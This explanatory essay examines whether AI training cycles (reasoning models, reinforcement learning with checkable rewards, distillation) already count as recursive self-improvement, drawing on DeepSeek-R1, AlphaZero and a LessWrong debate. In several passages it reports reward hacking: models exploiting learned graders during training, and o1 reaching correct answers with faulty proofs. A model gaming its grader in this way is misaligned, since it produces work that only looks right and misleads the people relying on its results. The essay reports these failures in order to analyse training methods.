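# Recursive Self-Improvement and the Cycle of Scaling, Test-Time Compute and Distillation

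## Scaling, longer reasoning and distillation as a repeated training cycle

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system improves AI systems, and the improved systems then continue the process. For decades it was a thought experiment. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning model", which writes out long workings before it answers, and people have since argued about whether AI companies already run a version of RSI. Some observers say they do, because a model now reasons at length, its best answers become training data for the next model, and the company repeats the process at a larger scale. Others reply that people still supply the data, the problems and the tests, which limits the gains. A third group thinks the loop that matters is AI systems doing the research behind later AI systems, rather than this training cycle. Much of the argument depends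 on how the training works, and enough of the mechanics is public to describe it step by step.

### The older idea

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good called the expected result an "intelligence explosion". He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he thought its designers would first have to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. In his short deduction, Good started from a machine that already outdoes people at design and did not specify how large the improvement at each step would be.

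Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, later coined the term "seed AI" for a possible starting point of recursive self-improvement. The LessWrong wiki entry *Seed AI* defines it as a general AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human intervention. It might begin with very little intelligence and reach human level or beyond after many iterations. Neural networks looked like poor candidates because, according to the Alignment Forum's *Recursive Self-Improvement*, they would have a harder time improving themselves than a system designed for the purpose.

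Today's language models, however, are neural networks. The data and the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) change from one round of training to the next, but the source code can stay the same. So the training cycle differs from the one Yudkowsky described, whatever it should be called.

### The basic methods

A language model begins with pretraining. Engineers feed a neural network a huge body of text and adjust its weights until it predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) well, which produces a base model. Scaling means pretraining with more weights, more text and more computation. The base model used in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

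*Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time* (Snell, 2026), a doctoral thesis, starts from the premise that scaling up pretraining improves models broadly but brings slow gains on the hardest reasoning problems. It studies the alternative of test-time compute, which is the computation a model uses while answering. The model can use it for one long chain of reasoning, with checks and revisions along the way, or for many separate attempts, with a rule for choosing among them. The simplest rule is a majority vote.

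Snell compared a small model given extra test-time compute with a model about 14 times larger that answered directly, using the same total computation for each. The small model generally did better on easy questions, and also when the number of questions to be answered was small relative to the amount of pretraining. The larger model did better on hard questions or under heavy use, so longer thinking only partly replaces scale.

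How much a model gains from extra attempts also depends on the model. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that does not reason at length, 64 attempts at each problem of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition. Taking the majority answer raised its score from 9.3% to 13.4%. DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 79.8% with one attempt. The researchers' explanation is that separate attempts do not build on one another, while a model reasoning at length can go back and correct its mistakes.

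Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that outputs with a higher reward become more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program sets the reward by comparing the model's final number with an answer key or running the model's code against tests. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* describes the simplest version, in which a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and any other answer gets 0. The reasoning before the answer is not rewarded directly, so the model can develop any style of reasoning that tends to produce correct answers.

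Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another model, or of the same model given more time to think. The procedure is the same whether a model learns from another model's ordinary answers or from its own slower, more careful ones, but the limits on how much it can improve are very different.

People often call the combination of these methods a "loop", meaning a repeated development cycle in which a company trains one model after another. This is unrelated to the "looped transformer", a network architecture that passes data through the same layers several times to compute a single output.

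### One round

Suppose a company has a model and a large set of problems with checkable answers. A round goes roughly like this:

1. The model attempts each problem many times, say 16, with some randomness in the choice of tokens so that the attempts differ. A single attempt may run to thousands of tokens.
2. A grader scores every attempt. For arithmetic it can be a program with an answer key, for code a set of tests, for a formal proof a proof checker. For an essay it has to be a person or another model. A model as grader is risky, because training tends to find outputs that score well with it without being good. Researchers call this reward hacking.
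3. Engineers keep the attempts that passed and clean them up. A correct answer can sit at the end of a chain of reasoning that hops between languages or repeats itself, and such text makes poor training material.
4. They train on the result. One option is fine-tuning, which means further training on a small chosen dataset: the model learns to predict the kept attempts just as it learned to predict text in pretraining. Reinforcement learning is the other option, and it also makes use of the failures.
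5. The improved model starts the next round, on harder problems. Or the company carries the kept answers over to a larger model and begins again from there.

The fourth step deserves some arithmetic, since it determines which problems are worth having. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning used a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question the model produces a group of attempts, and each attempt gets a number called its advantage:

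advantage = (reward of the attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. In a group of 16 attempts at a problem, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a single success has an advantage of about 3.9 and each of the 15 failures has about −0.26, so training pushes strongly towards the rare success. With eight successes, the values are 1 and −1. With 15 successes, the one failure gets about −3.9, and training mostly pushes against it. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the problem has no effect on the model, so a problem is useful only while the model sometimes solves it and sometimes doesn't.

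The full GRPO objective also restrains changes to the model in two ways. It limits how much a single update can gain from changing the model's probabilities, and it penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek's engineers replaced that copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty measured drift from a recent version.

### Why the student can do better than the teacher

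A model can learn from training on its own answers because, although it could already produce them, it could not do so reliably or quickly. The teacher is the model with extra time and a grader, a combination that performs better than the model alone.

DeepSeek's finished R1 model gives an idea of the gap. On AIME 2024 problems, a single attempt was right 79.8% of the time, and a majority vote over several attempts raised the score to 86.7%. For 90.0% of the problems, at least one of 64 attempts was right, and a grader with the answer key could have picked it out. A student trained on slow, graded answers therefore has a target well above the teacher's quick answers. The student may fall short, but the argument only requires the target to be higher.

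Snell studied a clean version of this called context distillation. A model receives a task with detailed instructions, works through it on a scratch-pad and reaches an answer. The same model then trains to give that answer directly from a minimal instruction. In one demonstration, the model first adds eight-digit numbers step by step, and after training it adds them in one go. Thinking when a question arrives is slow, and the model repeats much of the same work for every related question, so Snell wanted to do some of that work in advance and store the result in the weights.

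Ordinary distillation into a smaller model has no such gap to exploit, because a company trains the small model on the large model's normal answers. The goal is for the small model to match the large model's normal performance at a lower running cost.

A distilled model may copy its teacher poorly. Snell's thesis includes experiments with open models trained to imitate ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of these models' outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But training on more imitation data did not close the remaining gap, and it made the models worse on a test of factual knowledge. In one example, the imitation matched ChatGPT's layout and confident tone, but its content was completely inaccurate. Using larger base models steadily improved performance. These experiments tested imitation of general chat, and Snell also found that fine-tuning on a specific task can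 add new abilities efficiently. The results therefore raise doubts about broad imitation more than about distillation in general.

Distilled models do not raise the maximum capability by themselves, but they can still contribute to the cycle indirectly, because a company can afford more attempts per problem with a model that costs less to run.

### A worked example

The quantity to follow is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Say each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and

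pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Take 1,000 problems of equal difficulty and 16 attempts at each:

| Chance of success per attempt (p) | Problems solved at least once | Expected correct answers among 16,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 99.7% | 4,800 |
| 0.10 | 81% | 1,600 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 16 |
| 0 | 0% | 0 |

At p = 0.10, the model succeeds on only one attempt in ten, but one round still yields a correct answer to about 81% of the problems. Suppose that training on those answers raises p to 0.30, a value assumed for this example and not derived from the formula. The next round then solves 99.7% of the problems at least once, leaving almost no unsolved problems in the set for later rounds.

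Reinforcement learning can still improve reliability. When each attempt has a probability p = 0.30 of success, a group of 16 attempts nearly always includes both successes and failures, which provides a training signal. This signal also runs out as p approaches 1. At p = 0.99, all 16 attempts are correct in about 85% of groups, and those groups have no effect on the model.

The company now needs harder problems, but it can easily choose ones that are too hard. At p = 0.001, a round solves 1.6% of the set. To get back to 81%, the model would need about 1,700 attempts per problem instead of 16, roughly a hundred times the computation. At p = 0, no number of attempts helps. The method depends on problems the model solves occasionally, and every successful round changes which problems those are. Researchers still dispute whether training can ever bring a problem up from p = 0 or only raises chances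 that were already positive.

Problems in a real set vary in difficulty, so an average score can hide some that more sampling barely helps to solve. If R1 had a 79.8% chance of solving each AIME problem, 64 attempts at each would almost certainly solve them all. It actually solved 90.0%, which means it failed a tenth of the problems on all 64 attempts and solved most of the others nearly every time.

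### From expert iteration to DeepSeek-R1

The method is older than reasoning models. In 2017 Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber called it expert iteration and applied it to the board game Hex. A slow tree search found strong moves, a neural network learned to imitate the search, and the improved network then made the search stronger. DeepMind's AlphaZero used much the same method in chess and Go.

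Eric Zelikman and colleagues brought the idea to language models in 2022 with STaR, the "Self-Taught Reasoner". *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI Team, 2025) describes such methods as repeatedly fine-tuning a model on those of its own chains of thought that lead to correct final answers. When STaR's model could not solve a problem, Zelikman and colleagues showed it the right answer, asked for reasoning that led there, and added that reasoning to the training set as if the model had received no hint.

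R1 is the natural case to examine because DeepSeek published the details of its training, while OpenAI did not publish those of o1. DeepSeek's paper came out in January 2025, and a longer version appeared in the journal Nature that September. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) called the model "quite influential" among people in the field.

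DeepSeek trained two main models. The first, R1-Zero, is the purer experiment because the team applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with no examples of human reasoning to imitate. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. The reward gave equal weight to getting the final answer right and to putting the reasoning and answer in the required format. The team did not use a neural network to grade reasoning tasks because they had seen such graders become subject to reward hacking in large runs.

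R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, or to 86.7% with a majority vote over 16 attempts. Its answers grew longer throughout, although nobody rewarded length. At step 8,200 the engineers doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both the score and answer length jumped. Test-time compute therefore grew during training, and the model learned to use it.

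The pretraining text may have contained the test questions, so Guo and colleagues also tested the finished R1 on AIME 2025, which came out after its training. It scored 75%, against 80% for o1. The base model may also have already learned to reason from a stronger system. The team admit that some web pages in its pretraining data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, though they say they added none on purpose. As a control, they ran the same kind of training on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model released before o1. It scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the conventionally trained version of the same model. This gain is much smaller in absolute terms, but it must come from the training itself, because no reasoning model existed for that base to copy.

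The starting model matters a great deal. In early attempts with one model of 7 billion weights and another of 16 billion, the team saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. Substantial gains came only when they moved to models of 32 billion weights and more. They report that the smaller models fell into repetition as their answers got longer. The pass@k arithmetic suggests another reason, that a weak model solves too few problems for training to have anything to reinforce. A small model can still improve, as Qwen2-Math-7B did, but that model specialised in mathematics from the start.

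DeepSeek also tried following AlphaZero's method more closely, using an explicit tree search over parts of an answer, but lists this among its failures. Text has far more possible continuations than a chess position has moves, and the team found it hard to train the network that judges partial answers. Sampling whole answers and checking them at the end worked better.

### What people supplied, and what the second pass added

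R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used no human-written reasoning, but many of its problems came from people. DeepSeek's reasoning set had 26,000 mathematics questions from exams and competitions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bug fixes from real software projects, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, some of which were generated by programs. Each problem had a reference answer or a set of tests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. The base model had already learned from ordinary web pages and e-books, which included a good deal of worked mathematics and code.

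R1-Zero was also unpleasant to read. It mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought, and it was weak at general tasks such as writing. So DeepSeek built R1 by going round again, this time with people more closely involved:

- The team collected thousands of prompts, sampled several answers to each from R1-Zero and kept the ones that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same manner, and people checked the results. Fine-tuning on this "cold start" set gave the model called Dev1.
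- Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with an added reward for sticking to one language, gave Dev2.
- The team then sampled on a large scale and kept about 600,000 correct reasoning samples, after filtering out mixed languages, long paragraphs and code blocks within the reasoning. Where no rule could check an answer, the language model DeepSeek-V3 compared it with the reference. They added about 200,000 samples on other subjects, such as writing and translation, partly from earlier DeepSeek training data. Fine-tuning on the whole set gave Dev3.
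- A last stage of reinforcement learning mixed reasoning problems with general requests and gave R1. Learned graders for helpfulness and harmlessness came in only for the final 400 of its 1,700 steps, since more of that tended to end in reward hacking.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of the field, says that learned graders are feasible at that point only because the earlier stages have made the model's reasoning solid.

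The 800,000 samples from this round average about 5,400 tokens each, or some 4.3 billion tokens in total. That is 0.03% of the size of the base model's pretraining data.

Guo and colleagues tested every stage:

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming (%) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
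| Codeforces, contest rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (%) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, quality of general answers (%) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The second pass improved programming a lot and general answers even more. On competition mathematics, it mostly recovered what the cold start had lost. R1 finished about two points ahead of R1-Zero on AIME but stayed behind it on the science questions. This is not a fair test of whether rounds build on each other, because DeepSeek designed the second pass to make the model usable and kept the same base model throughout. Still, nearly all of the gain in mathematics came from the first run, so R1 does not show reasoning improving sharply with each cycle.

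### The distilled models

DeepSeek then did distillation in the ordinary sense, fine-tuning six smaller open models from the Qwen and Llama families on its 800,000 samples, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, about three times GPT-4o's score. The 32-billion-weight Qwen model reached 72.6% and the 70-billion-weight Llama model 70.0%. All six scored below their teacher's 79.8%, but the gains were large for training that used little compute. The distillation also worked much better than the ChatGPT imitations in Snell's experiments, plausibly because the samples were mostly full chains of reasoning with checked answers, in the same subjects as the tests.

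To test whether a small model could match a distilled one without learning from a larger model, the team trained the base version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. It scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the distilled version, and scored lower on every other test in the comparison. Distillation is therefore the better choice for a company that has a strong large model and wants a good small one.

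Distillation doesn't help the owner of the strongest model, who has no better model to copy. Guo and colleagues write that distillation is economical and effective, but that getting past the human level may still take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. On that view, the improvement in each cycle has to come from scaling and reinforcement learning, and distillation spreads it to cheaper models. They also write that reinforcement learning needs hard reasoning questions, a reliable verifier and enough computation.

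## The case that the training cycle is already self-improvement

DeepSeek's second pass barely changed its scores in mathematics. OpenAI's reasoning models appeared to improve much more. The company announced o3 in December 2024, three months after it released o1, with record scores on several hard tests, but it didn't publish how it got from o1 to o3. People who think the training cycle already counts as self-improvement base their argument partly on that jump and partly on older experiments with board games, where outsiders can inspect the whole process.

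### A model made to train the next one

In January 2025 Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who has long written about AI scaling, argued in a comment on the LessWrong post *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* that much of the point of a model like o1 is to generate training data for its successor. Every problem o1 solves can become a training example for o3, once someone trims the dead ends from the transcript. Gwern thought the post overlooked this use, because it mostly treated o1 and o3 as products that would be expensive to run.

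Broken into premises, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A model that reasons at length, or makes many attempts, finds better answers than the same model answering at once.
2. Where a company can check the final answer, it can keep the successes and tidy them up.
3. A model trained on those solutions does quickly some of what its predecessor could only do slowly.
4. With the same long thinking time, the new model solves problems that its predecessor couldn't, because its first guesses are better.
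5. Those solutions train the model after that, at whatever size the company can afford, and so on.
6. An AI system is then producing the material for a better AI system, which produces better material in turn. That is recursive self-improvement, even if no system ever touches its own code.

R1 is decent evidence for the first three premises. One commenter doubted the tidying in the second premise, because models seem to learn badly from reasoning that has been reordered or shortened. DeepSeek's small models learned a lot from filtered transcripts, but the filter mostly discarded messy samples and did not remove wrong turns from good ones.

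The fourth premise matters most, because without it a company gets a faster version of the same model and the process stops. Gwern relied here on a point often made by Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, that even a short search can make a network perform as well as a network hundreds or thousands of times larger. A company that saves the results of such a search can, as Gwern put it, "train on data generated by an advanced model from the future".

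If so, the company has little reason to sell its best model. It could instead use the computation to generate more training data, then distil the result into a better model that is also cheaper to run. Gwern was mildly surprised that OpenAI had released o1-pro, its most expensive version of o1. He expected that outsiders would never see many of the intermediate models, much as Go players never saw DeepMind's program a third of the way through its training.

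He attached many caveats. After readers reacted strongly, he added that he did not think OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can match people at most intellectual work) or was about to. He was trying to work out what OpenAI's staff believed, since several had become strikingly optimistic in public. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said in November 2024 that he could see a path where "the work we are doing just keeps compounding". Such optimism is weak evidence about the technology, and another commenter complained that many of the excited "insiders" online had never shown that they worked at OpenAI.

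Gwern also acknowledged that the gain might come only once. Companies had already seen one such jump from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and then progress went back to ordinary scaling. He thought the same might happen with o1-style training unless it began to improve skills far from the ones it trained.

### AlphaZero

The model for the fourth premise is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go in 2017. It combines a neural network with a search procedure. As *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes it, the network takes in a board position and returns an estimate of the position's value, v, along with a probability for each possible move, p. These are only first guesses, and training improves them as follows:

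- The search explores possible continuations, using p to decide which moves to look at and v to judge where they lead. It returns to promising moves more often, so the number of visits to each move is a better guide than p was.
- The program chooses its move from those visit counts, and plays a whole game against itself this way.
- Training shifts p towards the visit counts, and v towards the actual result of the game.
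- The next search starts from the improved guesses, so it gets further with the same number of positions.

This took AlphaZero from random moves to superhuman play. After that much training, the network needs little search to play well. Gwern estimates that it plays Go at about the level of a human professional without any search, and a few moves of lookahead make it superhuman.

The program gets new information from two sources outside its network. The search applies the exact rules of the game, so it finds the actual position that follows each move. The rules also determine who won each finished game, regardless of what the network predicted. Training on this information tends to correct the network's wrong guesses, whereas training only on its own predictions would preserve them.

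### What search and training each buy

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far search and training can replace each other. It used Hex, where two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect their own two sides of the board. The rules are simple, and enlarging the board makes the game harder.

Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and he saved 2,800 snapshots at different stages of training. The snapshots then played one another in about 700 million matches, 1,024 per pairing. He rated them on the Elo scale from chess, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often each player wins. He set the top of the scale at zero, the rating of MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes.

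In a small side experiment, Jones took snapshots trained on the 9×9 board and changed only how much they searched during a match, from one position per move up to 512. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which fits new curves to some of these data, notes that the search used in training stayed at 64 positions throughout. Any difference between two points on one snapshot's curve is therefore due entirely to test-time search.

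More search helped a lot, but each snapshot's rating followed an S-shaped curve and eventually levelled off. Jones found that each tenfold increase in training compute could reduce the test-time compute needed to reach the same rating by a factor of about fifteen, until the search was down to a single position.

Suppose a network needs 512 units of test-time compute per move to play at some level. At Jones's rate, ten times the training would bring that down to about 34 units, and a hundred times to about 2. Removing the search would take roughly 200 times the training, since 15^2.3 is about 512 and 10^2.3 is about 200, so Brown's "hundreds" is about right for Hex.

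Jones had expected test-time search to need much less compute than this. His explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve the network's play in every position that might arise.

Gwern also concluded that the gains from search alone level off. He called it "a stimulant drug that juices your score immediately, but asymptotes hard". If brute search were enough, he argued, computers would have solved chess in the 1960s, because it was never hard to examine more positions than a grandmaster does. The hard part is knowing which positions to examine. The program needs a better network to do that, and it can use its own searches to train one.

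Jones's data support this, but they also show that search plus retraining levels off too if the network stays the same size. Each network's rating also followed an S-curve during training and reached a plateau, even though the network was learning from its own searches throughout. Performance kept rising across Jones's experiments because larger networks continued to improve past the level where smaller ones stopped. This fits the usual description of the training cycle, which includes scaling.

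A commenter objected that Jones never used one network's searches to train a larger one. Gwern replied that the method already permits this, because at each step the company can train any new model to imitate the current combination of network and search. OpenAI did something similar with its program for the video game Dota 2, changing the network's design several times during training without restarting. Gwern also thought Jones was a better guide than Snell, who compared a small model that thinks for longer with a larger one that answers directly. Snell kept the models fixed and looked at average performance, whereas the cycle keeps producing new models and depends on the hardest problems they can solve.

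In Hex, while a model was still improving, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points, so a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two matches in three. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* mentions similar results for Connect Four and Pentago. The process therefore keeps working as long as compute keeps multiplying, but it shows no sign of speeding up by itself. If AlphaZero counts as recursive self-improvement, RSI has existed since 2017, and that form of it produced very strong board-game players but went no further.

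### The disputed Claude story

Gwern cited Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as evidence that companies already worked this way. He wrote that Anthropic had trained a large model he called "Claude-3.6-opus", kept it private, and distilled it into the smaller and cheaper Sonnet.

The story seems to go back to Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis. According to the passage quoted in Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, Claude 3.5 Opus performed well, but instead of releasing it, Anthropic used it "to generate synthetic data and for reward modeling" (training a grader) to improve Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DIGITIMES, summarising other press reports, instead attributed the delay to 3.5 Opus falling short of Anthropic's internal targets.

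In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied the rumour in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, writing that no "larger or more expensive model" had played any part in training 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* took this to mean that Sonnet was not trained on synthetic data from 3.5 Opus. The programmer Simon Willison likewise understood the rumour to be that Sonnet was distilled from a larger model.

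Amodei's denial may not cover both versions of 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released. He dated the training to nine to twelve months earlier, in early 2024, which fits the version released that June. Gwern's "3.6" was a popular nickname for the upgraded version released that October. Amodei has an interest in how people see his company's models, but he was in a position to know, and he denied the story on the record. The story shouldn't count as evidence for the training cycle.

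Companies do distil large models into small ones. Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, told the Latent Space podcast that distillation had let several generations of Google's small Flash models match or beat the previous generation's larger Pro model. When the hosts asked whether Google was distilling from an even larger unreleased model, he said only that it had many kinds of models, some of them internal. Even if Google were doing this, it would add little to the argument that the training cycle is already self-improvement, because a small model that catches up with its teacher doesn't raise the maximum capability.

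The evidence would be stronger if a company's best model had produced the data for a still better one. Gwern inferred that this had happened between o1 and o3, and he may have been right, but OpenAI has not published the details. The commenters disagreed about whether o3 had a larger base model than o1.

Amodei's essay suggests a more ordinary explanation for the jump. Reinforcement learning on chains of thought was new, and companies had spent very little on it, so raising the budget from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. If so, o3 could have improved a great deal through more of the same training, without o1's transcripts.

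One report from the time even offers contrary evidence. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* cites anonymous employees who said OpenAI found that pretraining on synthetic data made Orion, its intended successor to GPT-4, too much like earlier models. But the report concerns pretraining and does not say whether anyone had checked the data for correctness, so it is more a reason for caution about synthetic data in general than a test of the second premise.

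### What Altman and Dehghani meant

Two later statements from inside the companies sound like confirmation. Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* on 10 June that the tools OpenAI had already built would help it find new scientific insights and create better AI systems. He granted that this was different from an AI system updating its own code with complete autonomy, but called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

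Fortune (2025) explained that Altman's larva metaphor referred to researchers who use AI to develop better AI, not to models that learn from their own answers. Altman supported the point with reports from scientists who felt two or three times more productive than before. He then described other self-reinforcing loops, including one in which the economic value of AI pays for more infrastructure to run it.

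Mostafa Dehghani, a Google DeepMind researcher who has worked on the Gemini models, comes closer to Gwern's meaning in an interview that The MAD Podcast (2026) released on 2 April as "AI is Already Building AI". According to Video Highlight's automatic summary, *AI is Already Building AI*, he said that new models build heavily on the previous generation, and he thought much of this was already happening without the public, or even many researchers, noticing. The summary misspells his name, so it is a poor guide to his exact words.

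Dehghani distinguished loops inside a model, which goes over a problem repeatedly while it answers, from loops in how models are developed. His example of a development loop was Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project, in which AI agents carry out research and engineering. The development loop therefore includes much more than the training cycle. He expected full automation to "close" the loop eventually, so he evidently thinks people are still part of it.

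Of the three, only Gwern had the training cycle specifically in mind. Even in his reconstruction of OpenAI's thinking, the cycle leads up to a model such as o4 or o5 that can automate AI research "and finish off the rest". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says "We are not there yet".

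### Go has a perfect score

Gwern himself pointed out a weakness in the AlphaZero analogy further down the thread. Go has exact rules and every game has a definite winner, so "AlphaZero cannot reward-hack the Go simulator", he wrote. Most work can't be scored this way. A program can't tell whether a summary of a book is good, and a model that thinks longer about the summary may produce a worse one. Gwern therefore expected o1-style training to level off.

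Defenders reply that mathematics and programming are similar to Go. Proof checkers and software tests give definite results, and in both fields checking a solution is usually easier than finding one. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published in July 2026, describes how a company can have an AI generate many mathematics problems and train on the examples that pass a check. It reports that synthetic data seem to fill gaps in a model's skills fairly well in such fields. Amodei also said the big gains were in "objectively measurable tasks" and in reasoning that resembles them.

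They only come close, however, because the usual check covers only the final answer, not how the model reached it. One commenter reported that o1 had reached the right answer with a wrong proof on nearly every question of the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. A company that keeps every transcript with a correct answer will also keep many transcripts with faulty reasoning.

Gwern thought this was the right way to start. He argued that if only one attempt in a thousand reaches the answer, a company that also demands a valid formal proof may have no successes to train on. Once the model has improved, the company can go back to the easiest problems with stricter standards and work up to the harder ones again. The plan is plausible, and it resembles what DeepSeek did when it let R1-Zero reason in any style and cleaned up the transcripts afterwards.

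A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true, but even stricter standards won't enable it to assess whether the theorem is worth proving. In Go, by contrast, winning is the whole aim, so the score fully measures success. Dehghani described a similar limit, according to the Video Highlight summary. He saw formal verification as a powerful way to keep an improvement loop going, but less useful in messy areas such as medical advice, where nobody can write down a clear proof.

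Some defenders argue that gains in mathematics and code would be enough. One commenter thought OpenAI was probably wrong about how widely its gains would spread, but that mastering these two fields the way AlphaZero mastered games would still speed up AI progress enormously, because building AI consists largely of mathematics and code. Gwern wondered whether OpenAI's staff also planned to get AI systems good enough at both and then hand them the remaining problems. This version of the argument doesn't require the training cycle to work in every field, but it still depends on skill at checkable problems carrying over into research, which involves a lot of judgement about what is worth trying.

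Besides checkable results, AlphaZero had the advantage of playing against itself. Its opponent improved exactly as fast as it did, so it never ran out of games at the right level. A model learning mathematics has no such opponent, so DeepSeek had to rely on exams and contests that people had written.

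## The case that gains remain tied to human data and tests

Sceptics start from those exams and contests. Most of them accept that the training cycle works. Their complaint is that every known run has consumed things people made, and that a company can't get more of those things just by buying more chips. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Training improves a model mainly at what its text, problems and graders cover.
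2. People write most of the text, choose the problems, build the graders, and decide which benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) count as progress.
3. Outside a few fields such as mathematics and code, models can't yet do these jobs well enough to replace people.
4. So the cycle's gains still depend on people.

The weak reading of this conclusion is that the cycle goes only as fast as people supply what it needs. The strong reading is that human input limits the total gains, however many rounds are run. The strong reading requires a much bolder third premise, that models can never do these jobs.

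### Text written by people

In 2024 people mostly worried about running out of text. Tamay Besiroglu, then at the research institute Epoch AI, told Fortune (2024) that companies can no longer scale up models efficiently once they hit the limits of their data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from a research group that studies rapid AI progress, accepts that limited data already reduces the gains from pretraining. But overall progress kept up because companies found new techniques such as reinforcement learning.

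Newer versions of the argument concern skills that the training data doesn't cover. A company may have thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of how an analyst built one. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed, formerly of the research centre GovAI, argues that this is normal, because the internet mostly describes work and rarely records anyone doing it. Code is the main exception, because the text is the work. Reed compares training a language model for most other jobs to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

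Science has the same gap. According to *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, publications rarely capture how researchers design experiments, investigate failures or discuss results with colleagues. AI research depends on a lot of unrecorded skill, such as knowing which experiments are worth running and how to operate enormous computing clusters. Reed told Transformer that much of the relevant knowledge is in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has run yet.

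The usual reply is that AI systems could become more sample-efficient, meaning they would learn more from the same amount of data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars needed far more practice. If an AI system could learn as efficiently as the teenager, a modest set of recordings might be enough for each job. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, expects AI systems to find such a learning method quickly once they do AI research themselves, since human learning proves that one exists.

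Reed answers that the record of improving sample efficiency is weak, because much of the apparent progress came from better data rather than better algorithms. He adds that if the relevant data doesn't exist, even a perfectly efficient learner has nothing to learn from.

The second answer is correct but may imply only a short delay, because unrecorded data can be easy to collect. Forethought's essay gives the hypothetical example of 1,000 people in a given job wearing cameras and recording their screens for four months, which would yield over 300 years of experience. Transformer put a similar idea to Reed, with every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera. He expected the first attempt to fail after months of recording, and thought that many such delays would add up to years. Companies may also refuse to hand over the data, which often gives them an advantage over competitors.

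### Problems chosen by people

Much of the training now takes place in reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can act and a grader scores the result. One might be a copy of Airbnb's website where the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. Reed cites Mechanize, a company that builds these environments, as saying that one engineer spends about a week on each to fix one observed failure in a leading model. Reed doubts that such piecemeal work leads to general ability.

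Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI companies and the start-ups that supply them. Several said they want a model to pass a new task at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%. Tasks therefore become too easy to be useful as the model improves, as expected from the pass@k arithmetic, and somebody has to keep making harder ones.

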